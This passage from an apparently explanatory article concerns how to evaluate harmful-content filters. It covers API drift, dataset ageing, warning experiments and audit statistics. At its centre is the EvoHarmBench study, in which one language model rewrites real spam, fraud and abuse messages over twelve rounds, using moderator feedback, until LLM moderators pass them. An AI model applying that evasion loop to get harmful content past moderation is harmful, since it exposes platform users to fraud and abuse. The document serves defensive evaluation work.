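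It isn't known which update made the difference. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) describe a model in *A New Generation of Perspective API* that processes text byte by byte and handles disguised words better than the alternatives they tried. They used a program to disguise their test comments, and they note that these weren't meant to be a realistic sample. But the model's launch in December 2021 added ten languages and didn't change the existing ones, including English.

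Some weaknesses remained. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026), which concerns negated insults, reports that Perspective had not significantly improved since the 2017 study, in which "not an idiot" scored 0.73. Perspective could have improved on misspellings without improving on negation.

Meanwhile, Perspective's toxicity ratings of ordinary text were falling. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored about 99,000 snippets that Perspective had first rated before September 2020. By February 2023, the number rated toxic had dropped from 21,744 to 11,676. In a ranking of 37 language models by the toxicity of their output, rescoring the same text moved one model from 35th place to 23rd. A general increase in strictness therefore probably doesn't explain why the score for "idiiot" recovered. Hartmann, Tonneau and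 colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, add that Google retrained the model without version numbers or a list of changes, so scores from different years are hard to compare.

Researchers will soon be unable to rescore text with Perspective. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs it, will keep the service active until 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped accepting usage requests in February and won't help users move to a replacement. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets. These preserve old results, but researchers can't use them to find out how Perspective would have rated a new attack.

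### How a set of real attacks ages

A test set also goes out of date because language changes, though the effect is harder to measure than it seems. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 and reports that most were worse at detecting hateful posts from later years. GPT-4o's F1 for hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60.

But hateful posts also became rarer in the sample, which by itself lowers F1. One small model apparently rated every post harmless, and its scores imply that the hateful share fell from about half in 2017 to about 30% in 2022. Recall works out at about 80% for GPT-4o and about a third for Perspective in both years, so most of the apparent ageing of these two detectors comes from the change in the mix of posts.

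Their other experiment is better evidence. They compared each model's decisions on 341 sentences before and after one word was swapped for a recent coinage with the same meaning. Six of the 20 models changed their decision in more than 10% of the pairs. GPT-4o did so in 9.4% and Perspective in 2.9%. The experiment didn't test ordinary synonyms, which might also have changed some decisions.

Test sets go out of date faster because attackers respond to the filter. A real attack is often collected because some filter missed it. Once the developers train on it, the filter catches it and senders have a reason to stop using it. Filters then still earn credit for blocking an attack that few people send, while the test set omits its replacements. Evaluators can collect new attacks only after they appear, so to estimate how a filter will handle the next version, they have to simulate the attacker's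 response.

### Twelve rounds of rewriting

*EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests defences against attackers who reword after being blocked, starting from real attacks. Its 5,002 Chinese messages come from shopping, social media and local-services platforms, and each had got past a platform's filter before a user reported it. A language model selected the messages that seemed to be disguised. Five professional moderators labelled them, with two working independently on each message and a third checking the result.

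The messages cover five kinds of harm, with about 1,000 of each: pornography, abuse, spam, gambling and fraud, and advertising that draws people away to other sites or accounts. The researchers sorted them into 229 groups of between 5 and 25 messages with similar content and disguises. They then tested each moderator, a language model prompted to look for the relevant kind of harm, against an adaptive attacker, meaning one that changes a text after seeing that it was blocked:

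1. A second language model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, rewrites every message in a group using one shared approach.
2. The moderator passes or blocks each rewrite and gives its reason.
3. DeepSeek compares each rewrite with the original and scores how recognisable the harmful meaning still is.
4. DeepSeek proposes a new approach based on these results, and the program keeps it only if it improves the group's score.

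The program repeats this for twelve rounds. For each message, b is 1 if the moderator passes the rewrite and 0 if the moderator blocks it, and c is the score for recognisable harm, from 0 to 1. The group's score is the average of b × c. In the final results, a rewrite counts as a success if b = 1 and c is at least 0.5.

Without the condition on c, the program could win by making every message harmless or unreadable. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* found that more heavily disguised words were harder to understand, though it also used language models to measure understanding.

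These are the results for seven leading models of the time:

| Moderator | Missed as sent | Missed after twelve rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |
| **Average** | **38.4%** | **80.3%** |

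The average success rate ranged from 62.5% for abuse to 91.7% for pornography. Success rates rose mostly in the early rounds and then levelled off.

The rewriting more than doubled the average miss rate but hardly changed the ranking. The same three models lead in both columns, and after rewriting they are within 0.2 points of each other. Their lead over the rest grew, with Gemini's lead over Qwen rising from 2.4 points on the messages as sent to 9.8 after twelve rounds. A buyer comparing these seven models would have had much the same shortlist from the original messages alone, but less reason to rule out the fourth model.

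Jian and colleagues also fine-tuned three small open models on 5,000 real messages from a moderation platform, half of them harmful. This helped little against repeated rewording. The miss rate after twelve rounds fell from 92.2% to 89.1% for Qwen3-4B, but rose from 91.2% to 91.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 90.6% to 92.5% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The paper doesn't give these models' miss rates before any rewording, so the training may still have helped against attackers who don't revise. It may also have reduced false alarms, which the test didn't measure.

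### Whether the successful rewrites were still harmful

To check the readability rule, people judged 438 rewrites that the moderators had passed:

| Score for recognisable harm | People judged harmful | People judged harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.5 (counted as a success) | 228 | 44 | 83.8% |
| Below 0.5 (not counted) | 128 | 38 | 77.1% |

The rule's precision is therefore 83.8%, the share of counted successes that people considered harmful. It counted 228 of the 356 rewrites that people considered harmful, so its recall is 64.0%.

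The last column shows that the rule barely separates harmful rewrites from harmless ones. The rows differ by about 7 points, with a margin of error of about 8. The rule's precision is high mainly because most of the passed rewrites were harmful, whatever their score. Jian and colleagues also describe the sample inconsistently, writing that they drew 260 rewrites from each side of the threshold but reporting 272 above it.

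They call the success rate a conservative lower bound because the rule leaves out many rewrites that people still found harmful. But the rule also counts some rewrites that people found harmless, and the two errors may not cancel out. If the percentages in the table hold for the seven leading models, about 67% of all their messages (0.838 × 80.3%) were successes that people would call harmful. Adding 77.1% of the remaining messages, which assumes the moderators passed them all, gives an upper limit of 82%. The true rate could therefore be lower than 80.3%, but it is still far above the 38.4% for the messages as sent.

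### How much of this applies to real traffic

Both averages cover only messages that had already escaped a filter, so neither is the miss rate on all attacks. Suppose a platform's old filter stops 90% of attacks. A new filter would miss 38% of the attacks the old one let through, but only 2% of those it stopped. Its miss rate on all attacks would be 0.10 × 0.38 + 0.90 × 0.02, or 5.6%. The language model that selected the messages may also have made the collection easier by leaving out disguises it didn't detect.

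The averages also don't reflect how common each type of attack is on the platforms, because Jian and colleagues capped each group at 25 messages to keep a few common patterns from dominating. Reweighting the results would require knowing how common each pattern was before the cap.

They acknowledge that the benchmark includes no innocent messages, so GPT-5.5's lower miss rate on the original messages could come from better judgement or from blocking more messages overall.

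The biggest uncertainty is the rewriting itself, which is synthetic even though it starts from real messages. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the moderator, the success rate depended heavily on which model did the rewriting and scoring:

| Rewriting model | Success after twelve rounds |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 73.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.3% |

Gemini missed 37.1% of the messages in their original wording, so twelve rounds of rewording with Qwen gained less than 3 percentage points. An attacker using GPT-5.5 would have done better to send the originals. GPT-5.5 refused, removed the harmful content or added warnings in about 79% of cases. Someone who tested only with GPT-5.5 might have concluded that Gemini was robust to rewording. DeepSeek's 73.0% isn't an upper limit, since a more skilful or more willing model might do better.

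The attacker in this test also has advantages that a real one usually lacks. It receives the moderator's reasons, whereas a real blocked sender may learn only that a message didn't appear. It can submit about 260 messages per group over the twelve rounds without consequences. Hosseini and colleagues suggested temporarily blocking users who fail repeatedly, which would make it much harder to send that many from a single account.

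Another experiment in the paper is closer to an attacker who can't practise on the target. The researchers took 1,000 finished rewrites aimed at one of the three leading moderators and submitted them unchanged to the other two. The success rate was between 48.7% and 55.4%, which is 14 to 21 percentage points above each moderator's miss rate on the messages as originally sent. With feedback from the target, the increase was 36 to 41 points, so a little under half of the effect carried over.

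### What people do after a warning

There is no evidence that real users revise a message for twelve rounds. The closest data come from sites that warned people when they were about to post a comment that looked offensive.

OpenWeb, a company that runs comment sections for news sites, tested warnings to commenters in 2020 with about 50,000 users and 400,000 comments. Simon, in *OpenWeb tests the impact of “nudges” in online discussions*, reports that 34% of those warned edited the comment, 36% posted it unchanged, 18% reposted it and 12% gave up. Some of those who edited kept the insult and disguised it, but Simon doesn't say how many. The Anti-Defamation League's design guide, *Posting Content and Comments*, quotes an OpenWeb executive as saying that the company had seen some disguised insults, though fewer than it expected.

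Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2022), in *Reconsidering Tweets*, ran a larger experiment at Twitter. After a warning, people sent 69% of the tweets unchanged, revised 22% and cancelled 9%. The more warnings someone had received, the more likely they were to send the next tweet unchanged.

These results suggest that most people who write something offensive don't try to evade the filter. But both sites let people post anyway, so nobody had to disguise a comment to get it published, and OpenWeb allowed only one edit per comment, so its data couldn't include a second attempt at evasion. The users were also ordinary commenters, who have much less reason to keep trying than a fraudster who earns money from each delivered message.

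A platform can measure persistence in its own logs by linking blocked messages to later, similar ones from the same account. It can then weight the results of an adaptive test. Let wⱼ be the share of attacks whose sender is willing to make up to j rewrites, and sⱼ the share of attacks that get through within j rewrites:

expected miss rate = Σ wⱼ sⱼ

With invented figures:

| Rewrites the sender will try | Share of attacks | Through by then |
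|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 20% |
| 1 | 20% | 35% |
| Up to 3 | 8% | 50% |
| Up to 12 | 2% | 70% |

The expected miss rate is 26.4%, closer to the 20% in a test without rewriting than to the 70% after twelve rounds. This assumes that persistent senders' first messages are as hard to catch as everyone else's. The calculation uses the success rate after every round, so a report should include all of these rates, not just the last.

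### A schedule for a filter in use

No single test covers both a changing filter and changing attackers, so a platform needs several, run at different times.

| Test | When to run it | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of real attacks | At every update, and monthly if an outside company runs the filter | Whether the filter has changed | Goes out of date |
| Fresh sample of attacks | Every three months, or after a new campaign | Recall on current attacks | Depends on how the attacks were found |
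| Adaptive test | Before a major release | How quickly rewording defeats the filter | Depends on the rewriting model |
| Random audit of passed messages | Every week or month | How many attacks got through | Takes a lot of reading |

The fixed set should stay out of the training data and should include innocent messages so that the team notices if false alarms rise. Running it regularly also reveals unannounced changes. To catch such changes, Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that public rankings that rely on an outside scoring service rescore a control set each time a model is added, and rescore everything if the control set's scores have moved.

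The fixed and fresh sets are most useful together. In this invented example, the team has kept a working copy of last year's filter and runs both versions on both sets of attacks:

| | 2025 attacks | 2026 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 filter, recall | 85% | 68% |
| 2026 filter, recall | 93% | 79% |

The update raised the filter's recall by 8 points on the old attacks and 11 on the new ones, but the attacks also got harder. If the team compared only last year's result (85%) with this year's (79%), the update would seem to have made the filter worse. The fresh sample has to include blocked messages as well as delivered ones, for the reasons given under "Collecting attacks from real attackers".

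In the adaptive test, the rewriting model should get only the feedback a blocked sender would get. The team should use at least two rewriting models, include the unaltered messages as round zero and have people check a sample of the successful rewrites. Rewrites that pass this check can join the next fixed set, labelled to distinguish them from authentic attacks, because a dataset's origin is easily lost. For example, in their comparison with earlier benchmarks, Jian and colleagues list PCR-ToxiCN as 12,000 items made by rules, but Guo and colleagues, who built it, describe it as 500 naturally occurring comments from RedNote.

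### Estimating what the filter missed

Platforms often check a sample of the messages their filter flagged. Before the Twitter experiment, Katsaros and colleagues had people label 1,929 flagged tweets, and 95% were toxic. That is a good estimate of precision, but it doesn't measure how many offensive tweets the filter missed. To estimate that, reviewers have to read a random sample of the messages that passed.

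Suppose a filter blocks 10,000 of the million messages it receives in a week and passes the other 990,000. Reviewers check the blocked messages and find that 90% were harmful, so the filter caught about 9,000 attacks. They then read 5,000 randomly chosen passed messages and find 20 attacks, or 0.4%.

attacks missed = 990,000 × 20 ÷ 5,000 = 3,960

recall = 9,000 ÷ (9,000 + 3,960) = 69%

The estimate is rough because it is based on only 20 attacks. The Wilson interval, which suits small percentages better than the usual margin of error, puts the share of attacks among passed messages between 0.26% and 0.62%. This implies about 2,570 to 6,110 missed attacks and a recall between 60% and 78%. Uncertainty about the 9,000 blocked attacks widens the recall range only slightly if the team checked a few hundred blocked messages.

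An audit of this size can detect large changes between weeks but not small ones. A rise from 20 attacks to 40 is larger than chance usually produces, but a rise from 20 to 30 could easily be chance. Even if reviewers read 1,000 passed messages and found no attacks, nearly 3,000 of the 990,000 passed messages could still be attacks.

Reading only the messages that the filter nearly blocked would save work but miss attacks that the filter rates as clearly harmless, which were common in the study by Biswas. The platform can sample borderline messages more heavily and weight the results, but it also has to read some of the other messages.

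Reviewers will overlook some disguised attacks too, especially code words they don't know. The team can measure this by mixing known attacks into the pile without telling the reviewers which they are. If the reviewers find 90% of these, the 20 attacks they found in the example imply a true count of about 22, and the estimate of missed attacks rises from 3,960 to 4,400. The known attacks should be recent and as hard to recognise as the ones that get past the filter, or the correction will be too small.
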